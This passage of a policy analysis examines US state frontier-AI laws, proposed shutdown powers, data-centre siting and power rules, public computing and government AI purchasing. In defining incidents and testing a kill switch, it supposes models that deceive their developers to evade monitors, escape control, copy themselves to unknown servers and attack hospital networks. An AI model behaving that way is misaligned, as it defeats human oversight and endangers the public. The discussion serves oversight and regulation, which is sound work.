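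- News of an escaped model wipes $100 billion off the stock market. This doesn't count, because the law excludes losses in the value of shares.

SB 53 mostly leaves out the third case, in which a person uses a very capable AI assistant to attack a water system, even though this is one of the likelier disasters of the next few years. Ordinary criminal law covers the attacker, but SB 53 does not require the developer to assess the risk.

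### What developers have to report, and when

The list of incidents that companies must report is narrower still. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as one of four things: someone accesses or steals a model's weights, leading to death or injury; a catastrophic risk actually causes harm; people lose control of a model, causing death or injury; or a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

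Under California's statute, a company has to report it if a model escapes control and one person breaks an arm as a result, but if a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of the most capable model in the world, the company doesn't have to tell the state until somebody is hurt. The statute's definition for whistleblowers also includes property damage, so an employee could be free to report a theft that the employer could keep quiet.

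This narrow definition may not cover the hacking incidents that prompted Governor Newsom's September order. Nobody reported deaths or injuries, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. Only the last category, deception, could apply, and a company's lawyers could dispute what "materially increased" means. Newsom asked for a definition that covers those incidents, which suggests his officials doubted the current one does.

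California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. New York and Illinois give 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. If a San Francisco company has good evidence on 2 March that its model has been deceiving its monitors, and confirms it on 20 March, its reports to New York and Illinois would be due by 5 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 20 March and has until 4 April. From January, a New York department that mostly supervises banks and insurers may therefore be the first government body to hear about a failure at a San Francisco laboratory.

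If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the company to report within 24 hours. In these cases the report goes to an "appropriate" authority, such as the police, and the company has to work out which one that is. If an AI agent attacked a hospital in Charlotte, for example, the company would probably have to contact an authority in North Carolina.

### Who checks, and what a violation costs

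California deliberately postponed checking developers' safety claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that governments face a dilemma because acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed. SB 53 responds by collecting evidence. Companies design and publish their own precautions, and the state gains some power to check what they say.

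The Carnegie study was published in November, before California had released any figures on incidents. It argues that early decisions, such as which companies the law applies to, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape the system for years. It also argues that the state needs better evaluators, fuller incident reports and a response to recursive self-improvement. One author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the study has joined OpenAI. The regulator and the companies are recruiting from the same small group of people who understand these laws well, though that isn't a reason to dismiss the study.

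From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and show it the unredacted documents. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the company substantially complied with the law, including its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good, so a company could pass by carefully following a poor one.

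The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Saurous had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since the claim reflects badly on METR's own line of work.

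The penalties are small relative to large developers' revenue. California's $1 million maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the threshold for a large developer, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion. A developer that refused to register in New York or Illinois would pay $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the fees it owed. Only the attorney general can sue for the larger penalties.

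The laws probably work mainly in other ways. They prohibit companies from publishing false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, and they protect employees who report dangers. A public lawsuit over a safety lie would cost a publicly traded company with nervous customers much more than $1 million. The threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent for a company that people already distrust.

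City governments can do little in this area. California's SB 53 overrides any local rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks adopted since the start of 2025, so San Francisco can't set stricter rules on those risks for the companies based there. The Illinois General Assembly has reserved the regulation of frontier models for the state.

### What California has done since

The idea behind SB 53 came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the June 2025 expert report that Newsom commissioned after his 2024 veto. He signed the law on 29 September 2025. A year later, two more bills awaited his signature. *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) had described them in June as setting standards for outside assessments of AI.

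Senate Bill 813 creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations, outside bodies with the expertise to review AI models for safety risks. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither bill seems to require frontier developers to give reviewers access, because Newsom asked in an executive order signed the same month whether the state should require that.

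Under California's order N-9-26, officials must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the groundwork for the auditors' register by 1 December 2027. They also had until 16 November 2026 to send the governor recommendations for changing the law, and he published the result on 18 November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

Four outside experts advised on the report, which proposes much more than transparency. According to the Governor of California, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training and development and after release. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

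According to Lost Coast Outpost, companies would have 48 hours to report an incident, less time than in New York or Illinois. The state would license auditors, could revoke their licences, and might assign them to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Contractors and former employees would get the whistleblower protections that current employees already have. A surcharge on auditors' fees would help pay for CalCompute, the state's planned public cloud.

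Assigning auditors is the best idea on this list because it removes the pressure Saurous described, with little burden on anyone. Disclosure of computing power is nearly as good. Officials can't enforce a cap on self-improvement unless they can see how much of it is happening.

### The bills of 7 December 2026

Lawmakers filed more than a dozen AI bills on the first day of the new session, including one that would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Two of the bills cover most of the November report.

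Assembly Bill 1, the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act* (2026) lists the advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI as co-sponsors, and Attorney General Rob Bonta's department also backs the bill. Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would cover more companies and extend the rules to model development. The blogger Mowshowitz read the text and found in *RTFB* (2026) that it would place evaluators inside the companies, treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and lower the computing threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. The bill also has a section on emergency shutdown.

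White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, describes Senator Josh Becker's Senate Bill 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, as combining transparency duties with limits on developers' use of computing resources. Mowshowitz says it would cap the share of computing power that goes into AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety, and make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. The state could also limit the speed of AI progress and adjust those limits over time.

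Under the waiting period, a company would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. If its models helped build a successor every four months, the company would get three generations a year. A two-month wait each time would cut that to two.

One weakness of the computing cap is that it limits the share of computing a company can use for research, not the amount. Under a hypothetical 20% cap, a company with a million chips could use 200,000 for research. If it bought two million more, it could use 600,000. An OpenAI employee who supports other parts of SB 27 told followers he was worried about this kind of cap, although several others at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have praised the bills. They were speaking for themselves, not for their companies.

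Mowshowitz endorses both bills, but AB 1 only on the assumption that lawmakers fix its technical problems. He writes that he wouldn't have endorsed something like SB 27 a year ago because he would have worried too much about poor or overly aggressive implementation. He also thinks the bill would put the companies it covers at a disadvantage. He supports it now because he thinks AI might begin improving itself within a year. Readers who think that is many years away have much less reason to accept the risk.

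Neither bill has had a hearing or a vote. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes another package, which includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, and it is in the same position. The dates that matter next are:

- **1 January 2027:** the Office of Emergency Services publishes its first summary of incidents, without company names. The Department of Technology recommends whether to update SB 53's definitions.
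- **4 January 2027:** the legislative session begins in earnest. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes over from Newsom in January, has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".
- **1 January 2028:** the usual start date for a law passed in 2027, unless two-thirds of each house vote for it to take effect at once.

Congress could also pass the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. That would block much of AB 1. A shutdown order or a cap on computing power probably falls outside those three areas.

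### Could California shut down a model in Texas?

Suppose a San Francisco company runs a model on rented servers in Texas and, for its European customers, in Ireland. It has also licensed a copy of the weights to a cloud provider in Singapore. One of the company's AI agents starts attacking hospital networks and copies the model to another server without the owner's knowledge. The company refuses to act, and California, which by then has the power to order shutdowns that it is now debating, uses it.

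| Copy | Who can switch it off | What California's order could do |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | The company | Probably stop it |
| Ireland | The company | Probably stop it |
| Singapore | The cloud provider | Make the company end the licence, but not make the provider delete its copy |
| Unknown server | The server's owner, if anybody finds it | Nothing directly |

The order would apply to servers in Texas because it would bind the company, which is in California. Courts can order a person under their jurisdiction to act elsewhere, and an engineer in San Francisco can switch off a server in Dallas. If the company still refused, a judge could hold it in contempt. The state would also need a much larger fine than SB 53's $1 million, which would do little to deter a company willing to defy an emergency order.

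A California shutdown order would be much weaker against a company based in Texas. California could stop the company from serving customers in the state, but would have little chance of making it switch the model off everywhere. *AI Worker Protection*, a proposed California ballot initiative, deals with this by covering work done in the state and models offered to its users, and excluding activity elsewhere that has no real connection to California. The RAISE Act has a similar limit. A shutdown law with such a clause would be safer in court and would still cover most of the leading developers, because most are in California.

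Federal contracts could also be an obstacle. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If AB 1 keeps that clause, a developer might argue that it can't switch off a model that a federal agency is paying for.

An order would therefore work best against a company that still controls its model and doesn't want to stop, and least well against a model that has escaped, which is what most people imagine when they hear "kill switch". Even then, stopping the company's own copies would help. A frontier model needs a lot of expensive chips to run, so an escaped copy could run in few places for long without somebody noticing the cost.

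### Objections to a shutdown order

A company that received such an order would probably complain first that no judge had reviewed it. The governor's summary describes an immediate order and doesn't mention a hearing. But in 1908 the US Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy food it considered rotten without first holding a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. A mistaken order against a leading AI model could do more harm than one against a warehouse of poultry, which costs a few people some money, because it could cut off millions of users, some of them in hospitals. A sensible law would make the order expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it, and would let officials stop one version or one agent without stopping everything.

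Whether a kill switch is technically possible depends on what it has to switch off. A company can stop its own copies of a model by cutting off their servers, and the November report would require developers to demonstrate that they can do this. The September order also raised the idea of having an outside body keep testing the switch. Knowing when to use it is harder. In the incidents that led to the order, some agents went unnoticed for months, during which a switch would have been useless. Spending on evaluators inside the companies would probably prevent more harm than spending on the switch.

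Companies may also argue that a shutdown violates the First Amendment, since models produce text and courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. This argument would be strong against an order to shut down a chatbot over opinions in its output, but much weaker if the law allowed shutdowns only for things a model does, such as breaking into a network. Disclosure rules are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, but SB 53 reduces that risk by letting developers redact trade secrets and reuse the safety documents they already publish.

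AI companies can also threaten to leave California. That threat isn't very convincing against audits and incident reports, because moving to Austin wouldn't get a company out of rules that apply to any model offered to Californians. New York and Illinois also have nearly the same laws, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard. The threat is more serious against SB 27, because a limit on internal research applies where the research happens, and a company could do that work in Texas or Abu Dhabi. Leaving would still be slow and expensive, since many of the researchers have homes and families in the Bay Area. California would find out how serious the threat was only after passing the bill, so it would be wise to start with a loose cap and tighten it.

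### The AI these laws assume, and the AI California's staff rules assume

On the same scales as the strategies, these laws assume far more capable AI than almost any of them.

| California rules | Capability level | Safety level |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the state's own use of AI, since 2023 | 1 | 1 |
| SB 53 | 3 | 4 |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | 3 | 4 |
| November 2026 recommendations, AB 1 and SB 27 | 4 | 4 |

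SB 53 gets a 3 for capability because it requires developers to report models that deceive them, which would be pointless if AI could only draft text and search for information. New York and Illinois get the same scores for the same reason. California is the only government covered here with an official plan for AI that builds its successors, since its cap on recursive self-improvement makes sense only at level 4.

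The schedules in these laws suit slower AI progress. Developers review their frameworks and officials review the definitions once a year, and Illinois's first audits start in 2028. If AB 1 and SB 27 pass in the ordinary way, they will take effect about 13 months after they are filed. Over those months, the length of task AI can finish will grow about twelvefold if METR's November doubling time holds. Lifland and colleagues forecast their automated research milestone for 2027, so the cap on self-improvement could take effect after the self-improvement it is meant to limit. Supporters in the legislature should try for the two-thirds vote that would bring the bills into effect sooner.

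If the final law used the governor's phrase "without human input" to define recursive self-improvement, a company could avoid the cap by having one engineer approve each step. A limit based on how much of the work AI does would be harder to avoid, but compliance would also be harder to measure.

California's policies for its own staff, by contrast, are useful but assume that AI helps an employee who then checks the result. In the September order, Newsom lists what his administration has done since 2023: guidelines for buying and using AI, required training, advice on how AI tools affect vulnerable communities, reports on preparing state workers, and some pilot projects. A March 2026 order added protections for civil rights and privacy.

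Some of the difference is reasonable, since a clerk who uses a chatbot to answer letters is far more likely to send out a biased or wrong letter than to lose control of the chatbot. But state agencies may be using models from the same companies that SB 53 regulates. If a developer told the Office of Emergency Services that its model had been deceiving its monitors, the office could pass the report to other agencies, but SB 53 doesn't require it to. Staff at the motor vehicle department might keep using the model for weeks before they read about the problem in the news. One sentence in AB 1 could fix this by requiring the office to warn every state agency that uses the model.

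## Using permits, power supply and public computing

California has most of the leading AI companies but few of their largest data centres. Those data centres are in places such as Abilene, Texas, and Memphis, Tennessee, whose states have no safety law for frontier developers. But those states and their cities have a say over the land, electricity, water and tax treatment that a data centre depends on.

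Regional governments set terms for the private data centres they host, and a few also build public computing. Hosting matters far more for advanced AI, because no regional government owns a computing site close in size to a leading company's.

### What a host can demand

The usual measure of a data centre's size is the electricity it can draw, in megawatts (MW). According to SWVA Today, Virginia's 451 data centres together use 3,583 MW, an average of about 8 MW each. Sites for frontier AI are much bigger. OpenAI's partners planned the Abilene campus for about 1,200 MW, about a third of the Virginia total.

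Most of the new rules apply only above a certain size.

| Government | Date | Size | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | March 2025 | 100 MW | Large customers get separate power contracts, so that others don't pay for them |
| Texas | June 2025 | 75 MW | Connection fees, disclosure of duplicate requests, and power cuts in a grid emergency |
| Alberta | June 2025 | 75 MW | A limit of 1,200 MW on all new large connections until 2028 |
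| New York | 14 July 2026 | 50 MW | A pause on state environmental permits |
| Pennsylvania | 18 August 2026 | 25 MW | Two tracks for state permits, with tax relief only for projects that meet conditions |
| Virginia | 18 September 2026 | 25 MW | No state help with preparing sites or speeding up permits |

Land-use permits usually come first, and they are mostly local. Virginia's counties decide on zoning, and Governor Abigail Spanberger's Executive Order 22 did not change that (All Virginia News, *Spanberger’s EO 22 Rewrites Virginia’s Data-Center Rules Without Declaring a Moratorium*, 2026). She ordered a toolkit, due by mid-January, with questions that local officials can ask developers about electricity, water, noise and backup generators. She also barred state agencies from signing new non-disclosure agreements that hide a project's incentives or demand for resources. County officials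 can still sign them, so residents may learn more from the state government than from their own county.

States have more control at the next stage, the connection to the grid. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, charges large customers at least $100,000 for the first study of their request to connect and makes them disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. This is meant to weed out speculative projects, since a developer may apply in several places and build in one. Alberta's grid operator instead set a limit, agreeing to connect 1,200 MW by 2028. Developers had asked for more than 16,000 MW, in a province whose record demand is a little over 12,000 MW. The provincial government still wants C$100 billion of data-centre investment within five years, so it encourages developers to provide their own power plants. It also plans a 2% levy, starting on 31 December 2026, on the computer hardware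 in grid-connected sites of 75 MW or more. Companies can deduct the levy from their provincial income tax.

Electricity tariffs determine who pays for wires and power plants. In August, Virginia's utility regulator ordered data centres to pay for transmission lines built only for them, according to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia orders data centers to pay for new transmission infrastructure*. Before that, households and small businesses could end up sharing the cost. Spanberger's order tells her chief energy officer to seek similar protection from other costs.

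Water rules are newer and less developed. The Virginia order names one groundwater area in the east of the state as short of cooling water and asks officials to write criteria for others. The state has also moved slowly on pollution. Canary Media's *Virginia slaps data centers with big new tax* reported that a bill to limit diesel generators to 500 hours a year became law only as a requirement for cleaner generators at new sites.

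Tax relief is the largest financial incentive a host government can offer. Beyer's *Spanberger issues executive order to hold data centers 'accountable'* (2026) traces the Virginia order partly to a months-long budget fight over tax exemptions. That budget created what Spanberger called a "first-of-its-kind consumption tax" on data centres' energy use, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro directed tax officials to grant new sales-tax relief on data-centre equipment only to projects that meet his standards for energy costs, community benefits, jobs and the environment (Morgan Lewis, *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers*, 2026).

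### New York's pause

Governor Kathy Hochul's moratorium is the bluntest of these measures, but it stops only one state department from issuing discretionary environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Projects can go ahead if their applications were complete by 14 July or if they need only local approval. Hochul has said the pause will last about a year, but under her order it lasts until state officials finish reviewing the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities.

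ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) noted that New York had not attracted the biggest sites, so the order mostly concerns data centers that might be proposed or built later. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12,000 MW, more than a third of the state's record peak demand. Over 8,000 MW of that joined the queue in 2025.

Lawmakers want to go further. The bill they passed on 4 June would define a large data centre as one of 20 MW or more and put some renewable-energy and labour duties on sites as small as 5 MW, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The bill was on its way to Hochul at the start of December, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (2026).

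Other governors have refused to go as far as Hochul. Janet Mills of Maine vetoed a similar moratorium because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Spanberger described bans as "walking away from the table", according to the Washington Examiner's *Spanberger draws a hard line on data center bans* (2026). She has a point, because a state with no data centres has no developers to make demands of. But a governor who has ruled out a ban has less leverage when a developer refuses her terms.

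None of these measures concerns what the computers do. Hochul's order scores 0 on both the capability and the safety scale, because it would make as much sense for buildings that held bank records. The blog post *VA Gov. Abigail Spanberger Lays Out "New Nation-Leading Standards and Initiatives"* (lowkell, 2026) quotes the five "pillars" of the Virginia framework: openness with communities, the environment, affordable power, clean energy and jobs. Model safety isn't among them, although the order's title refers to "unprecedented risk" from AI. Spanberger gave AI risk to a separate task force on lost jobs, privacy and cybersecurity, so that part of the order scores 2 on both scales.

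### How an electricity forecast becomes a forecast about AI

North Carolina's AI roadmap had no forecast of what AI will be able to do, but the state's energy planners have to estimate how much of it there will be. Duke Energy, the main utility, expects total demand on its two North Carolina systems to grow by 16% to 60% over 15 years, according to the North Carolina Energy Policy Task Force's *Interim Report* (2026). The state's electricity use grew 7% in the previous two decades. The forecast works out to between about 1% and a little over 3% a year, so even the low end is nearly three times the old rate.

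Most of the gap between 16% and 60% comes from disagreement about AI. Data centres make up 30% of the business projects Duke is tracking across the Carolinas but 80% of the electricity those projects would need. Duke expects new business projects to use 29,000 to 33,000 gigawatt-hours a year by 2030, up from 1,800 in 2026. That increase is more than a fifth of all the electricity North Carolina uses now. Growth of only 16% by about 2040 is hard to reconcile with Duke's forecast unless many of the projects are never built or use much less power than they requested.

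The high end of Duke's range is roughly what would happen if companies kept buying chips at about the present pace and filled the buildings they have reserved. The low end is roughly what would happen if investors lost patience, or if chips and models became efficient enough that companies needed far less power. The low end doesn't necessarily mean that AI stops improving. A model that did twice as much work per unit of electricity would be more useful and might also leave a power plant idle, although so far companies have generally used such savings to run more AI.

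The evidence has been moving towards the high end. Duke's list of large projects at an advanced stage grew from 8 in spring 2023 to 38 in autumn 2025, according to NCSEA's *Analyzing Duke Energy's 2025/26 Proposed Carbon Plan*. In August 2026 a Duke executive told investors that signed contracts had raised the forecast to the high case, Industrial Info Resources reported. A signed contract is much better evidence than a place in a queue. But Duke has a financial interest in growth, since regulated utilities earn a return on what they build. The task force has sensibly proposed that someone other than Duke do the forecasting. Its next report is due on 15 February 2027.

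Pennsylvania's planners rely on an even longer projection. Shapiro cited a forecast from PJM, the regional grid operator, that summer peak demand will grow by 74,000 MW by 2045, mostly because of data centres (MeriTalk). Nobody knows what AI will be like in 2045 or how much electricity it will need. But a gas plant approved now will probably still be running then, so the state has to assume some level of future demand.

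### Who pays if the demand doesn't come

Duke argues that data centres can lower everybody's bills. A company spokesman told WUNC (2026) that more sales spread a power system's large fixed costs over more customers. This is correct if the sales happen, but if they don't, households have to cover more of those costs.

Suppose today's demand is 100 units and Duke builds for 60% growth, expecting to spread its fixed costs over 160 units. If demand grows only 16%, the same costs are spread over 116 units, and the fixed cost per unit is 38% higher than planned. A household with a $150 monthly bill, half of which pays for fixed costs, would pay about $28 a month more.

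This is the worst case, because Duke builds in stages and would stop when the demand failed to appear. Its 2026 plan, which Utility Dive summarises, uses a base forecast of about 30% growth in winter peak demand and recommends 14,000 MW of gas plants and about 4,500 MW of nuclear, among other things. If Duke built for 30% and got 16%, each unit would carry about 12% more than planned, or $9 a month on the same bill. (That treats peak demand and total demand as growing together, which they may not.)

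Who pays the extra depends on the contracts.

| What happens | Who pays for the unused capacity |
|---|---|
| Duke builds, and the data-centre company never signs a contract | All customers, or Duke's shareholders if regulators find that the spending was imprudent |
| The company signs, but uses less power than it reserved | The company, up to its minimum bill, until the contract ends |
| The company leaves when its contract ends | Everybody who is still a customer |
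| The company goes bankrupt during the contract | Whoever guaranteed its payments; if nobody did, the other customers |

A "large-load tariff" is meant to make the company responsible in more of these cases. It combines minimum monthly bills, commitments of several years and exit fees, though the environmental group EDF stresses that its success depends on the details. Duke resisted the idea for months, then proposed its own version in late June. Big customers would pay a minimum bill for at least a decade, however much power they used (Ouzts, in *Duke Energy proposes special rules for data centers in North Carolina*). A settlement then committed Duke and the state's consumer advocate to file a tariff by the end of September.

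A decade is short compared with the life of a power plant. Gas plants usually run for 30 years or more, and Duke wants to run its reactors for up to 80. A data-centre company could pay every minimum bill and leave in year 11, with the people of Charlotte still paying for a plant that has decades left to run. Another customer might want the power by then, but that is also a forecast, and households would bear the cost if it were wrong.

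Latitude Media's *Duke Energy's light touch large load tariff could be a problem* criticises the June proposal and notes that Oregon's regulators had just approved a tariff that raises rates for data centres. Duke has voluntarily promised the federal government that it won't shift data-centre costs onto families. Governor Josh Stein and Attorney General Jeff Jackson asked the company to make the same promise to the state's utilities commission, where it would be enforceable, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Gov. Stein, AG Jackson Will Hold Duke Energy to New Federal Data Center Pledge*. Officials in New York are considering an insurance pool, paid for by data centres, to cover the cost of plants and lines that nobody ends up needing. That is probably the best protection if a company goes bankrupt, because it doesn't depend on one company's survival.

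If a tariff makes data centres pay for the capacity they reserve over most of a plant's life, a state such as North Carolina doesn't need to know whether the 16% or the 60% estimate is right.

### Public computing

Senate Bill 53, California's frontier AI law, created a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud that would support safe and equitable AI and give researchers access to computing. It would preferably be housed within the University of California. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027. The law made the project conditional on lawmakers funding it, and in November Newsom's officials were still proposing ways to raise the money, including the surcharge on auditors' fees.

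New York is further along. Empire AI, a consortium of the state's universities, has more than $400 million in public and private money and keeps its computers at the University at Buffalo. The state values it enough that Hochul exempted it from her own moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, along with university research sites and quantum computing facilities (MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*).

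Empire AI's second system, Beta, has 288 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Colossus 2, the Memphis site that Elon Musk's xAI began and SpaceX now owns, is the largest private AI data centre. In July 2025 Musk put its first batch at 550,000 chips of the same generation. Beta has about 0.05% as many, or one chip for every 1,900. Both sites may have grown since, but even with twenty times as many chips, New York would have about 1% of Musk's first batch.

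In training, a Blackwell chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed. At that rate, Empire AI's 288 chips would need about 11 years to do the 10²⁶ operations that make a model "frontier" under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Musk's 550,000 chips would need about two days, if all of them could work on one job.

A public cluster is still useful for research and for checking companies' claims about their models. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A cluster of 2,000 chips, which would cost perhaps $80 million at $40,000 each, could run a leading model for outside testers if its developer handed over a copy. Getting that copy would depend on a safety law or a contract. If CalCompute's designers want it to matter for advanced AI, they should plan for secure testing, which otherwise has to happen on the developers'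 own machines.

European regions mostly compete to host computers owned by others. The EU wants up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and by June 2025 the European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites in 16 countries. Spain backed a site at Móra la Nova, a small town in southern Catalonia. One gigafactory would have less than a fifth as many chips as Musk's first batch, but hundreds of times as many as New York has. Private investors are expected to pay most of the cost, and they will decide with the EU and national governments who uses the machines. A winning region gets construction work and a cluster of experts nearby, but little control over the machines.

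Chinese local governments tend to subsidise users of computing power. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of "computing vouchers" in July 2025, which help companies pay to rent chips. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered large data centres cheap electricity, in some cases at around half price, but only if they use Chinese chips.

### Does control over sites give control over safety?

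Gansu's discount is a small working example of an idea that appeals to many people who worry about advanced AI. A region that hosts the computers, they argue, can control how safely companies build AI. The argument has four premises:

1. Training frontier models takes very large sites.
2. Few regions host such sites.
3. A host can make safety a condition of building or running one.
4. Developers can't easily move elsewhere.

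A company can reach the legal threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁶ operations, without a very large site. At the chip speed above, about 13,000 Blackwell chips could do this in 90 days. At roughly 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would need 26 MW. A company could therefore train a model covered by all three state laws in a building half the size that triggers New York's pause, and only just big enough to lose state help in Virginia. If California lowers its threshold to 10²⁵, as Assembly Bill 1 proposes, the power needed would fall to under 3 MW, less than that of the average data centre in Virginia. The leading companies use far more computation than the threshold, so they do need large sites. Training at ten times the threshold would need 260 MW for the same 90 days.

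Even those companies don't need one giant building. Microsoft has linked its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they can work on the same training run. A government that hosts one of the linked sites has leverage over only part of a run, and the company can shift work towards the other state.

The second premise is only half true. Few regions host the very largest sites, but there are enough to compete with one another. Texas, Tennessee, Indiana, Wisconsin, Georgia, Louisiana and Abu Dhabi have one or are building one. None of the three states with frontier safety laws is on that list, so the governments most interested in the safety of advanced AI have little control over its hardware. If several hosts adopted identical conditions, developers would have fewer places to go to avoid them. The governors' bipartisan group would be a natural place to arrange this, but most hosts want the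 investment and any of them could gain by staying out.

Whether a host government can attach safety conditions depends on which tool it uses, and permits are a poor one. A permitting agency can normally impose only conditions that serve the purpose of the permit. When Shelby County, which includes Memphis, gave xAI an air permit for 15 gas turbines in July 2025, it could limit the turbines' emissions but had no power to ask what the computers were for. The applicant may also be the wrong company. At Abilene, Crusoe built the site, Oracle rents it and OpenAI uses it, so a promise about model testing in a building permit would bind Crusoe, which has no models.

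Tax relief is much better suited, because no company has a right to it. Pennsylvania's sales tax is 6%. On 100,000 chips at $40,000 each, the exemption is worth $240 million, or 240 times the maximum fine for a first violation of any of the three frontier laws. Shapiro has already made the exemption depend on jobs and clean energy, and he could also require whoever uses the chips to undergo independent safety audits. Illinois's AI Cabinet is studying something similar. Developers replace chips every few years, so a state could renegotiate each time.

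Federal law may also be less likely to override site conditions than rules for developers. President Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law that leaves state rules on data centres in place. That protection might not cover a safety audit that a state had merely attached to a tax break, and the FRONTIER Act, if passed, could block such an audit. But a condition that a company accepts in return for money is easier to defend in court than an order.

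The fourth premise is true of finished buildings but mostly false before they are built. A short move can be enough, as when xAI put some of the gas turbines for its Memphis computers a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, under a different state's regulators. Abu Dhabi, where a 5,000 MW campus is planned, is a more distant alternative. But the US government uses export licences to limit who can put advanced chips there and on what terms, and Abu Dhabi has to accept those conditions.

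Timing is the biggest problem for this argument. A host government has the most legal freedom before construction, when a developer can most easily go elsewhere. By the time the developer has spent billions and can't leave, it usually has its permits. Hochul's order doesn't apply to applications that were already complete, and Spanberger's doesn't expressly cancel existing approvals. So a state that wants safety conditions has to write them into something that expires, such as a tax exemption or a power contract. It also has to do this before the first big developer arrives, when officials are usually most eager to please developers.

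A host government can count chips and measure electricity, but even when it sets good conditions, it can't tell from a power meter whether a company is answering customers or training a successor model. A cap on computing for AI research would depend on that distinction. The government could realistically ask for a register of the largest sites, physical security against theft of model weights, a contact who can be reached at night, and a way to cut the power.

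Texas already has something close to the last of these. Under Senate Bill 6, utilities must be able to cut power to large customers that connect after 2025 when the grid is close to failing. Lawmakers wrote the rule for cold snaps and heatwaves, and extending it to AI emergencies would require a new law and someone with the authority to declare an emergency. Cutting the grid connection might not stop the AI, because many large data centres have enough backup power to keep running through a blackout and some of the newest have their own gas plants, so the law would also need to cover on-site generators.

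## Setting conditions when a government buys AI

Few regional governments host a large data centre, but nearly all of them buy AI, and a buyer can usually turn down a product without proving that it is dangerous. Purchasing rules assume that a product stays much the same after delivery, but an AI agent may behave differently after its model is replaced.

Suppose a city with 60,000 residents and 500 employees wants an agent to handle applications for home-repair grants. The agent would read each application, email applicants about missing documents, check their incomes against city records and order the payments. A company with 30 staff sells the agent for $60,000 a year, but the agent runs on a frontier developer's model, which the developer can change overnight.

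### Deciding how risky a purchase is

The rules a city applies to a purchase mostly depend on its price. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchasing in seven US cities. In many of these cities, staff could buy anything below a certain price with a government payment card, without competitive bidding or a negotiated contract. One IT director said his department struggled to find out about such purchases before they were made. An employee in his city had used a free transcription tool that could pass residents' information to its maker.

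Price is an even worse guide to an agent's risk, because the harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A $20-a-month agent with access to the payment system could lose the city far more money than an expensive translation service could.

Asking departments to identify their own risky systems doesn't work very well either. California's agencies report each year on their "high-risk" decision systems. They reported none in 2025 and six in 2026, including some they should have reported the year before (Johnson, 2026, *California admits using high-risk AI*).

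New South Wales has a stricter system. All uses of AI in the state government must go through its AI Assessment Framework, according to *AI for public servants* (Public Sector Network). Under an earlier version, an expert committee considered higher-risk projects that cost more than A$5 million (NSW Government, *New AI framework upholds safe use of transformative technology*). The committee assessed a dozen projects in its first year and required changes to all of them before they could pass (Brookes, *NSW govt to refresh AI framework*). One was a facial-matching tool meant to speed up background checks on people who work with children. This is good evidence that expert review can change what a government buys, although some of the changes may have been minor. But the home-repair agent would cost far too little to go before such a committee.

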